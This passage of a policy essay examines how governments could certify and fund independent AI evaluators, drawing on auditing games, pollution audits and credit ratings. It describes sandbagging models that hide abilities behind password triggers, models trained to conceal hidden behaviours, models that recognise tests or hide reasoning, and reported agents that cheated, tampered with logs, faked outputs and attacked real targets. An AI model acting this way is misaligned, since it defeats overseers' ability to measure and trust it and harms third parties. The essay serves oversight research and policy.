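- any subcontractors it would use
- the technical qualifications of its own staff and of those subcontractors

Section 3(c)(2)(B) lists what the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would issue the licences, must find before granting one. The applicant must have demonstrated its independence from the AI industry, and every element of its plan must be "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The second requirement is close to impossible to meet if read literally, because an evaluator can recommend a fix but the developer has to make it. The Under Secretary would probably have to read it loosely, and an applicant could then meet it with a well-written plan.

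Both texts allow for a performance test, because neither list of requirements is exhaustive. California's criteria are a minimum, and the federal list of findings follows the word "including". The federal bill also provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, to advise on granting and revoking licences. A panel on biological weapons would be well placed to design a test for evaluators in that field. But the Under Secretary would have only 180 days to write the licensing rules, which is a strong reason to start with paperwork.

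A written method is weak evidence of competence for two reasons. First, the method may be bad. The UK Government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. Second, even a good method may not help the people who use it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator with various tools for uncovering hidden behaviours in other models. Some tools produced accurate clues when the researchers tried them alone but did not improve the investigator's results. The investigator used them too little, could not separate the clues from noise, or failed to turn them into a correct hypothesis. Human evaluators may use such tools better, but an office can't tell whether they do from a list of their tools.

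The bill is even less demanding of compliance auditors, who need no licence. They must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A firm could arguably meet the experience requirement by having hired one consultant with that expertise.

### What the international standards check

Older industries rely heavily on standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, sends assessors to check whether a testing or certifying organisation meets the standard for its kind of work. The main standards only roughly fit the work of an AI evaluator.

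| Standard | Whom it covers | What assessors examine | Closest AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Whether methods are valid, how uncertain results are, staff, equipment, comparisons with other laboratories | Capability tests |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Independence, inspectors' competence, consistency of professional judgement | Adequacy assessments |
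| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Auditors' competence, impartiality, conduct of audits | Compliance audits |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Impartiality, evaluation and review, how the certifier decides | Certification of AI products |

ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, adds to 17021-1 for firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems (the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which a company runs its AI work). It sets out what the certifiers' auditors must know about AI and its risks, and how to work out the time an audit needs. In September 2025 UKAS was piloting accreditation for these certifiers. The UK Government thought accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible way to improve assurance firms in the near term, because the firms' services vary too much for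 a general set of skill requirements.

This is useful, but everyone involved can do their job properly without testing a model. UKAS checks the certifier, and the certifier checks that a company has a sensible process for managing AI. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) similarly argues that existing standards cover only parts of the evaluation process, although newer work such as ISO/IEC 42119 is extending the basis for testing systems throughout their life.

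The laboratory standard, 17025, comes closest to what a certifying office needs. It requires a laboratory to show that its methods measure what it claims they measure, and to compare its results with other laboratories' where such comparisons are available. In water testing, for example, an organiser can add a known amount of lead to a sample, send portions to many laboratories and see which ones measure it correctly. AI evaluators have almost nothing like this. The best equivalent would be a model with a known flaw planted in it.

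Without such a check, a well-run laboratory can be consistently wrong. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built a model called Oak that hid its skill at computer-security exercises. Oak performed badly when the description of its tools was indented by the usual four spaces, and much better when it was indented by two. A laboratory with a standard template would very likely use four spaces, so even with trained staff and reproducible results, it would report that the model was weak at hacking.

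An evaluator that loses its logs or changes its threshold halfway through a test is unreliable, however skilled its staff are, and nobody can check work it did not record. The office should therefore require applicants to have a management system before it spends money testing whether they can do the work.

### Credentials for people and specialties

An office could instead certify the people who do the evaluations, as is routine in aviation. Davis and colleagues report that US aviation certification requires outside auditors to complete training in AS9100, the industry's quality-management standard.

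Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered certification scheme for frontier AI. A foundation certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialists could then earn endorsements in capability evaluation, alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended), control, information security, cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations could earn accreditation through their credentialed staff and quality-management systems, and some buyers, such as governments, could require accreditation. People without a credential could still do limited jobs, such as technical analysis. The scheme would also offer extra training to academics, including graduate students, who often have the technical skills but no audit experience.

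The endorsements are the best part of the proposal because buyers can use them to see what an evaluator can do, as they can with the stated scope in Singapore's programme. The rules for organisations are weaker. A firm could meet them with the right certificates and good records, without anyone having seen it find a problem in an AI system. It might also keep its biosecurity accreditation after its only biosecurity specialist leaves, unless the office asks for notice of staff changes. A practical test for each endorsement would fix the first and larger problem, and the organisation should have to take it with the team it plans to use.

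Britain also chose to start with people, but more slowly. In its September 2025 roadmap, the government committed to convening a consortium of professional and quality bodies, which is to produce a voluntary code of ethics in its first year. The consortium will also help develop a framework of the skills AI assurance requires, and can then work towards professional certification or registration. The government suggests starting with auditors, whose work is more mature than the rest of the market. One model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a general standard of professional competence and describes the specialisms within its field.

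The British government's research with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, found that auditors of governance need more skill in leadership and strategy, while technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. All of them need to understand risks, regulation and the sector they work in. Firms train their own auditors because the relevant courses are expensive or of little practical use. The government therefore thought it might be premature to set up a regulated profession immediately.

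That seems right for the British market, which employs an estimated 12,500 people, most of whom will never enter a frontier lab. It is less convincing for frontier evaluation, where a government may need to choose among a handful of teams within months. That is too soon for a profession to form, but the government could test those teams directly.

### Planting flaws for applicants to find

A seeded test for compliance auditors can be fairly cheap. The office could invent a developer that promised to test every release for hacking ability, write the company's records, leave out the test logs for one release in five and add an unvetted customer to the approved list. The applicant would get the file and a deadline. The office would know the right answers because it wrote the file, and it could write another for the next applicant.

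Testing applicants on a model is much harder, because somebody has to build a model with a hidden flaw and prove the flaw is there. Researchers have begun to do this in exercises called auditing games. In 2025, Anthropic ran one in which teams searched a model for a planted objective. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), drew on it for a harder game later that year. They added harmless models with odd habits, so a team could lose by raising false alarms as well as by missing flaws.

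The game concerned sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true abilities during an evaluation. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless. Each sandbagger had a password that restored its full performance. With the password, it had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one task, so that the organisers could be sure the ability was there. A blue team of similar size then had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks. It had the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which is far better access than most outside evaluators get.

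The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It caught Oak but was more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging. It cleared the other sandbagger, Cedar, and wrote that this was "the only model that should be deployed". Cedar had learned to imitate a smaller, weaker model, so its deliberate mistakes looked like genuine ones.

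The organisers then gave the team another 80 person-hours and let it train the models on a few correct answers. One example was enough to bring out Cedar's hidden ability, and the team also cleared one harmless model. But it became less sure about Oak and ended with two correct verdicts out of five. It ran out of time to train Oak on the security exercises. According to the later analysis, that training would probably have exposed Oak.

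The exercise had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from a practice round, which is too few to give a reliable failure rate. The red team also trained its models directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer might, and sandbagging that arises by accident may look different. Still, the blue team were specialists with good access, and they would have failed any reasonable entrance exam built on these five models. An office should therefore try its test on evaluators it already respects before it sets a pass mark, because a test that none of them pass is mostly measuring the limits of the field.

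The results also suggest a fairer test. Training on a single correct example always brought out the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes raised the harmless models' scores too, so it could not reliably prove that a model had been hiding something. A capability test often doesn't need that proof, because the evaluator mainly needs to find out how much damage the model could do. An office could lock a known skill behind a password, ask the applicant for the highest score it can get without the password, and compare this with the score the password unlocks. A good applicant that is allowed to train the model has a realistic chance of passing, while one that only runs a standard set of questions will probably fail. A pass would be encouraging but not conclusive, because models locked in this way may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities for reasons of their own.

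*AuditBench* covers a wider range of flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring one country. They trained the models not to confess. Their AI investigator, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. Under a generous rule, it succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful tool raised this to 58% by having another AI write varied passages for the target model to continue.

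The average combines very different results for different models. The best tool exposed models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it more than 80% of the time. It helped only modestly with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all once those models had been through the stronger of the two kinds of training against confession. A newer investigator might do better overall, but an office would still learn little from a test in which every flaw had been planted in the same way. The researchers have released the models publicly, which makes them useful for practice but poorly suited to an exam, since candidates could study them beforehand.

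Adequacy assessments are the hardest to test, because experts may disagree about the right answer. An office can still plant an obvious defect, such as an absurdly high risk threshold. It can also give several applicants the same evidence and compare their conclusions, a measure Brundage and colleagues recommend for audit quality. Wide disagreement would show that some applicants are wrong, or that the standard is too vague to apply. Agreement is less informative, since evaluators trained in the same few places may miss the same problems.

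### How many flaws, and what pass mark

Many weak evaluators pass a short test by luck. Suppose one evaluator finds 90% of flaws and another finds 60%, and their chance of finding each flaw doesn't depend on whether they found the others. The pass mark is 80% in both tests.

| Test | Passes if it finds 90% of flaws | Passes if it finds 60% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 flaws, pass mark 8 | About 93% of the time | About 17% of the time |
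| 20 flaws, pass mark 16 | About 96% of the time | About 5% of the time |

The chance of passing is the sum of the chances of each passing score. With ten flaws, the weaker evaluator has about a 12% chance of finding exactly eight, a 4% chance of finding exactly nine and a 0.6% chance of finding all ten, for a total of about 17%. The longer test is better for everyone except the weaker evaluator, because luck tends to matter less over more attempts.

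The effect of a 17% chance of passing a weak evaluator depends on how many weak evaluators apply. In a young field with new money in it, most applicants may be weak. If 100 evaluators apply and only ten are good, the shorter test passes about nine good ones and 15 weak ones, so most of the certified evaluators are weak. The longer test passes nine or ten good ones and about five weak ones.

Retakes give a weak evaluator more chances to pass by luck. If it can take the ten-flaw test five times, with new flaws each time, it has about a 60% chance of passing at least once. With 20 flaws per test, five attempts give it about a 23% chance. An office could limit the number of attempts, require a long wait between them, or combine the results of all an applicant's attempts. It should also publish how many attempts each certified evaluator needed.

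These figures assume that the flaws are independent, but the *AuditBench* results suggest that they often won't be. An evaluator might find 90% of flaws planted through documents but only 30% of those planted through example conversations. That evaluator would pass about 93% of the time if all ten flaws in the test came from documents, but only about 11% of the time if five came from each source. Using more varied flaws can therefore improve a test more than using a larger number of them.

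The pass mark also needs a penalty for false alarms, because an applicant could catch every flawed model by calling all models dangerous. To win the AISI game outright, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any harmless model was. It also had to score at least four out of seven for the clarity of the evidence behind each accusation. An office could use much the same rule. The evidence score is especially useful because it helps distinguish an applicant that understood the flaw from one that guessed.

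Cost is the main argument against long tests. The AISI blue team had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours each. At that rate, a test with 20 flawed models and 20 harmless ones would take 1,920 hours, about a year's work for one person. A large consulting firm could afford this, but a university group of six probably couldn't. The office would also have to build the 40 models and replace them once applicants started discussing them with each other.

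A sensible compromise would be to give compliance auditors a long test, since invented files are easy to produce, and model evaluators a short one with very different flaws. The office would have to use the short test to exclude the clearly incompetent, grade the reasoning as well as the answers, and rely on later back-checks of real work to correct the test's mistakes.

### When the model recognises the test

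A model that picks up cues that it is being evaluated may behave well until the evaluation ends. Even an evaluator that rightly passed a competence test can then choose a sound method, follow it exactly and still report that a dangerous model is safe.

In May 2026 UK AISI published a report on this and related problems, drawing on 25 interviews with experts. Its summary page, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that oversight depends on audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. By December the institute had results from its own tests of unreleased models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow people to oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are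 weakening faster than the institute had expected. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic's figures come closer to showing an effect. The company used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for cases in which Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.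 The criticism is fair, because without that estimate a reader of the audit cannot tell how much to discount its good results.

Evaluators have often looked for signs of test recognition in a model's written reasoning before it acts, but this is becoming less dependable because models can do more without writing. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. If a model's written reasoning never mentions a test, that is now weaker evidence that the model did not suspect one.

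*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe that nothing is real. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the exercise during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. When the researchers replayed the events in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A certifying office can test whether applicants take such behaviour seriously by including a transcript in which a model attacks someone and says that the victim is imaginary. An applicant that dismisses the attack should lose marks.

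The office can also ask applicants to measure directly whether models recognise that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI lab. It also analysed how readily the models distinguished an evaluation from real use, and how well they could do so. Readers of an evaluation that reports "no sabotage" need this kind of analysis as well.

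Seeded tests can partly imitate the problem. Oak and Cedar were crude versions of a model that recognises tests, since each performed badly under ordinary test conditions and well when it saw its password. But their triggers were fixed, whereas a frontier model might reason about its situation, notice what the evaluator is trying and change its behaviour. Taylor and colleagues think such a model could be easier to catch, because its reasoning might give it away, or harder, because it could adapt. Until researchers can build realistic examples, an accreditation should state which kinds of concealment the evaluator has detected, and a buyer should not assume that it can detect others.

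## Who pays and chooses the evaluator

A competent evaluator may still soften its findings, because the company it evaluates is often its customer. According to Brundage and colleagues, organisations that assess AI generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier labs. The labs also choose their assessors, and neither SB 813 nor the FRONTIER Act removes that choice.

### Why lenient evaluators win business

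An evaluator can face pressure to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be. A strict evaluator finds more faults, so its client spends more on fixes and may have to delay a release. When the contract ends, the client can choose not to renew it without giving a reason. Some clients will try another firm, perhaps sincerely believing that the strict one was slow or overpriced.

That is enough to change a whole market. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all developers start with strict evaluators and half with lenient ones. Each year 30% of the strict evaluators' clients leave, compared with 5% of the lenient evaluators' clients, and everyone who leaves is equally likely to choose a strict or a lenient replacement. The strict evaluators' share of the market falls from a half towards one-seventh, the point at which they gain as many clients as they lose. This happens because developers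 leave strict evaluators more often, even though none of them goes looking for a lenient one.

An evaluation can be biased without anyone lying, because much of it depends on judgement. Staff decide, for example, whether to spend another week trying to draw out a model's best performance, or whether a missed test counts as a "material" lapse. A firm worried about contract renewal can settle each question slightly in the client's favour without noticing the pattern.

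Reputation gives evaluators a reason to be strict. A developer that wants the public to believe its safety claims gains little from an evaluator known to pass everyone, which is probably one reason labs have invited METR in. But a legal requirement would bring in developers that only want a pass, and they would look for a lenient evaluator. Mistakes also hurt an evaluator's reputation only once someone discovers them, which can take years.

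### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing these incentives works comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit by a private auditor they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the state regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

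The new system differed in several ways:

- The regulator assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if these back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

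Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates in the air, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

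Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This should worry a certifying office, because the auditors who misreported were evidently able to take a correct reading. They would have passed a competence test, and replacing them would probably have changed little.

The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the back-checks together, so it cannot show which change caused the 80% improvement. An office that adopted only one of them could not count on the same result. The accuracy bonus came a year later, but for every auditor in the new system at once, so any improvement in the second year might reflect either the bonus or just a year's experience of being checked.

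The result also applies better to some kinds of AI work than to others. A second evaluator can rerun a capability test, much as a second technician can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but an adequacy assessment has no comparable measurement to repeat. Gujarat's regulator could also punish or close a plant that broke the limits, so an honest report had consequences, while an honest report under SB 813 might have none.

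### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies are a closer match for adequacy assessment, because they sell a judgement about the risk that a borrower won't repay its debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the 1970s the main agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated.

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, which created a natural experiment. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower on average. After S&P began charging them, its ratings rose to about the same level as Moody's. They rose most where S&P had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer. This comparison isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat experiment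 does, but it rests on one change at one firm, and a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate.

More competition among evaluators may not help. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Adding AI evaluators could have a similar effect if developers still choose among them, because a developer could take its business to a more lenient one.

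The 2008 financial crisis is the best-known case, but it is weaker evidence. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad models and a nationwide fall in house prices contributed to the downgrades, and would also have hurt the ratings of an agency paid by investors.

### Rules on fees and financial ties

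Legislators have mostly started with the simplest remedy, a ban on fees that depend on the result. Under SB 813, in the text on GovBuddy, an IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the findings. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, has a similar ban for compliance auditors and forbids developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other. For licensed IVOs, it requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosure of funding and revenue.

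The ban on success fees is useful because such fees would reward evaluators for passing everyone. But it covers only the current contract. An evaluator paid a fixed fee this year may still lose next year's work if the developer dislikes the result. Market rates can also be too low to pay for proper measurement, as they were in Gujarat, where the researchers set a higher fee to cover it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A ban on equity is easy to check, but a limit on dependence needs a numerical threshold. The international ethics code for accountants treats fees from one listed client as a threat to independence once they exceed 15% of the firm's income for two years running. If AI evaluators had to keep every client below 15%, a firm whose only income was fees from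 labs would need at least seven labs as clients. There are barely that many labs at the frontier, so a small specialist would need donors or government money to comply.

A big consulting firm would easily meet the 15% limit, but it may have other business with the same developer. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic would pay Accenture to embed evaluators at Anthropic. Accenture is so large that the fee can hardly matter to its income, but the two companies had announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell Claude models to businesses. Accenture could lose far more from damage to that partnership than from a cancelled evaluation. An office should therefore count all revenue that an evaluator earns from or through a developer, including consulting and resale. When Anthropic announced the evaluation arrangement, it said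 that pooled or government funding would be better.

Some ties between evaluators and labs don't involve money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No" and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some lab staff. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet accountants' independence standards, which would normally treat having lived with or dated the people under audit as a conflict.

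The comparison with accountants is fair but hard to act on. Accountancy is large enough to replace a conflicted auditor with one who has never met the client. Brundage and colleagues estimate that frontier evaluation employs perhaps a few hundred people. Many of them trained together or used to work at the same labs, so a strict rule on friendship would exclude much of the available expertise. A more workable rule would require the individuals on each assessment to declare close relationships and stand aside from assessing a partner's or housemate's team. Anthropic proposed something like this in June. Under its framework, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, the evaluator should be free of major conflicts "with respect to the individuals involved in conducting the review".

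### The $400,000 that was not a payment

METR's investigation of OpenAI in August 2026 would have complied with every rule about fees. In July, OpenAI's agents were working on hacking exercises, and around 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outsiders study what the agents had done. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of METR's report, explains that two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They took no payment from OpenAI, in line with METR's standard policy.

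OpenAI did give the investigators free credits to use its models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) values these credits at about $400,000. The investigators needed them because there were only three people to analyse roughly 1,300 agent transcripts. Three people working for six days is at most 18 person-days. Even at $5,000 a day, their time would have cost $90,000, less than a quarter of the value of the credits.

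A ban on result-dependent fees doesn't apply here, because METR received no fee. A ban on financial interests probably doesn't apply either, since METR gained no stake in OpenAI and could use the credits only for the investigation. But METR could not have done the same work without the credits, and OpenAI was free to withhold them, as it will be next time. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about access to models, which evaluators can lose by publishing something a developer dislikes. Evaluators that charge nothing are as exposed to this pressure as those that charge a fee.

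The credits also created a technical problem, because the investigators analysed the transcripts with a model from the same family as some of the attackers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity in the attack to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an internal model. METR reported a case in which an AI analyst failed to state explicitly that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR had no specific evidence that the analyst did this deliberately, and a model from another company might have made the same mistake. But the investigators could spend the credits only on OpenAI's models. With $400,000 in cash, they could also have paid for a second analysis by another company's model.

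None of this shows that METR softened its findings. Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor, describes agents tampering with logs, faking the output of commands and recruiting other agents to sacrifice their own tasks, which is unflattering to OpenAI. The summary also states which questions the agreement with OpenAI excluded. The arrangement is a risk because a less scrupulous evaluator could have worked under the same terms.

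A clause in SB 813 might cover the credits. It requires the agency to consider whether an IVO has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. Read strictly, this would disqualify almost every evaluator, because nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. The agency could reasonably ask instead whether the developer can withdraw its support when it dislikes the findings. If the law or the contract fixes the amount of computing before work begins, the evaluator still depends on the developer but has much less reason to fear losing support over its findings.

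SB 813 requires IVOs to report each year on relevant changes in their "sources of funding", and the FRONTIER Act's rules would cover "funding sources and revenue generation". An evaluator could honestly leave free credits out of both disclosures. The certifying offices should ask for the market value of everything a developer supplies, including credits, hardware, office space and staff time.

### Pooled money

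With pooled funding, developers or the government pay into a common fund, which pays the evaluators, so evaluators aren't paid directly by individual developers. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic asks governments to provide money or arrange pooled funding so that evaluators can remain "financially independent of any given developer". It also asks for help for new organisations that want to become evaluators.

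If five companies counted as very large developers under the FRONTIER Act and each spent the minimum $10 billion on AI over three years, a 0.1% levy on that spending would raise about $17 million a year, enough to buy credits for about 40 investigations on the scale of METR's. The pool could pay for computing in cash, which would let evaluators choose whose models they use for analysis.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and business customers in high-stakes sectors. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. This argument is good for ordinary accidents but weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer's loss stops at its policy limit. An insurer that covers a lab for up to $500 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Brundage and colleagues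 recommend more research before anyone settles on a payment model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

Paying evaluators from a pool doesn't change who chooses them. Under Anthropic's framework, each developer would still engage its own evaluator, so an evaluator would earn money from the pool only if a developer picked it. Suppose the pool pays $2 million per assessment. A lenient evaluator that keeps five clients earns $10 million, and a strict one that keeps two earns $4 million. The lenient evaluator would have the same $6 million advantage if developers paid these fees directly.

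Somebody also has to run the pool. If the labs control its board, they can jointly refuse to rehire a strict evaluator, which would be worse than each lab doing so alone. If a government controls it, a hostile legislature can cut the budget.

### Letting the certifying office choose

Having the office assign evaluators addresses the conflict of interest most directly, because a developer then cannot reward a lenient evaluator by hiring it again. The office can assign evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, or match them to the work. For AI, the sensible approach is to do both, by listing the evaluators accredited for the risk in question and then drawing one at random. The developer could have the right to object if the evaluator has a conflict of interest, such as also working for a rival.

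Rating agencies successfully opposed a similar idea. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study a system in which a board would assign agencies to rate complex securities, and to set one up unless it found a better alternative. The SEC published its study in 2012 but did not adopt the system. There are some serious objections to assignment. An agency that receives work regardless of quality has less reason to improve, and agencies have a reason to lobby the official who hands out contracts. The Gujarat experiment addressed the first problem with back-checks, so an office that assigned evaluators without checking their work would be copying only half of the experiment.

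The shortage of evaluators is a bigger obstacle for AI. If only three evaluators can assess biological risks and two have conflicts with a particular lab, a random draw will always select the third. Both the lab and the evaluator will know this. That can make the evaluator bolder, because the lab cannot switch to another, but it also leaves the office unable to discipline poor work. Assignment would still help at this stage by giving a newer evaluator work that labs might never offer it. The FRONTIER Act would probably need an amendment to allow assignment, since the bill requires the developer to retain the IVO.

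### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation limits how long an evaluator can keep a client. US law makes the lead partner on a listed company's audit step down after five years, while the EU generally makes the whole audit firm leave after ten. Ten years would be far too long for AI, but with frequent changes, new teams would repeatedly spend months learning how a lab trains, tests and stores its models. With only two or three evaluators, rotation can also become an exchange of clients, and an evaluator that expects to get a lab back in three years still has a reason to stay on good terms with it. For now, evaluators could rotate the person who leads each assessment and signs the report, which even an organisation of 20 people can manage.

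Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and evaluators, in either direction. An evaluator who has just left a lab may go easy on former colleagues or on their own past decisions. An evaluator who hopes to join a lab, which can generally pay far more than a non-profit, may avoid annoying it.

A long ban on evaluation work for all former lab employees would exclude many of the people who know how these companies work. A better rule would bar them from assessing their former employer for a year or two but let them assess its competitors. Shares are a harder problem, because former employees may hold private-company stock that they can't easily sell. They should not assess that company until they have disposed of the stock, however long ago they left. They may also have to stay off assessments of its competitors, since bad news about one lab can raise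 the value of another.

Moves from evaluators to developers need a different kind of rule. California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from working for whoever they like, so an evaluator there could not ban such moves in its employment contracts. A law could instead bar a developer from hiring anyone who led an assessment of it during the previous year. That would protect the assessment, but it might make evaluation jobs less attractive in a field that already struggles to recruit.

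### Rewarding evaluators that catch faults

Governments could also pay evaluators for finding faults. *Both Eyes Open*, a 2023 paper by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, warns that this can fail if evaluators are paid only when they catch unsafe behaviour, which the paper calls a "bounty incentive". The paper uses evolutionary game theory to model a market in which companies and private evaluators copy whichever strategies pay best. Under a bounty incentive, companies in the model learn to behave safely with careful evaluators and unsafely with careless ones, so the careful evaluators find nothing and earn nothing.

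They recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays the evaluator unless it discovers that the evaluator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. In an invented example that shows why this can work, careful evaluation costs an extra $30,000, the payment is $100,000, and a careless evaluator misses nine faults out of ten.

| Payment rule | Careful evaluator earns | Careless evaluator earns |
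|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each fault caught | –$30,000 | $10,000 |
| Vigilant, office discovers half of missed faults | $70,000 | $55,000 |
| Vigilant, office discovers a fifth of missed faults | $70,000 | $82,000 |

Under the vigilant rule, the careless evaluator is the one that risks losing its reward, because its clients cut corners. But the rule works only if the office discovers enough of the misses, which in this example means more than a third. The model is theoretical, and real evaluators may care about their work for reasons other than money. It is still a useful warning against paying evaluators for each fault they find. In the model, the value of any reward scheme also depends on how well the office can check.

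The FRONTIER Act has a harsher version of the same idea. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified fails to reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. The exception is when the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the model failed because the developer didn't make it. This gives the evaluator a strong reason to report problems, but it may also encourage defensive reports that list every conceivable weakness, so that the IVO can later say it identified the right one. And if only two or three IVOs exist, an official will hesitate to close one over one missed problem. Withholding part of a fee is a more realistic punishment, and it would be easiest if the fee came from a pool that the office controlled.

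## What the evaluator may see and publish

In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. It was more hesitant in a fuller, private version, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its best estimate was slightly under two, and it expected the true figure to be lower than that rather than higher, but it considered a speed-up of more than two "plausible". METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

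METR could make this correction only because it had seen the private report and was free to criticise the public one. Under a strict confidentiality contract, it would have known about the problem but kept quiet. A certificate of competence doesn't guarantee access or the freedom to publish, so a certifying office also has to examine the terms evaluators work under.

### Levels of access

Evaluators can reach stronger conclusions as they move down this table, assuming that each level of access adds to the ones above it.

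| Access | What the evaluator can find out | What it still cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether an ordinary user can get harmful help | Whether a model that refuses also lacks the ability |
| Version with safeguards removed | How much harm the model could do in the wrong hands | Whether the developer has a more dangerous model in-house |
| Internal models | How unreleased models behave in tests | Whether they misbehaved during training or real work |
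| Training records and monitoring logs | Whether a model misbehaved, and whether the monitors noticed | Whether anyone acted on the alarms |
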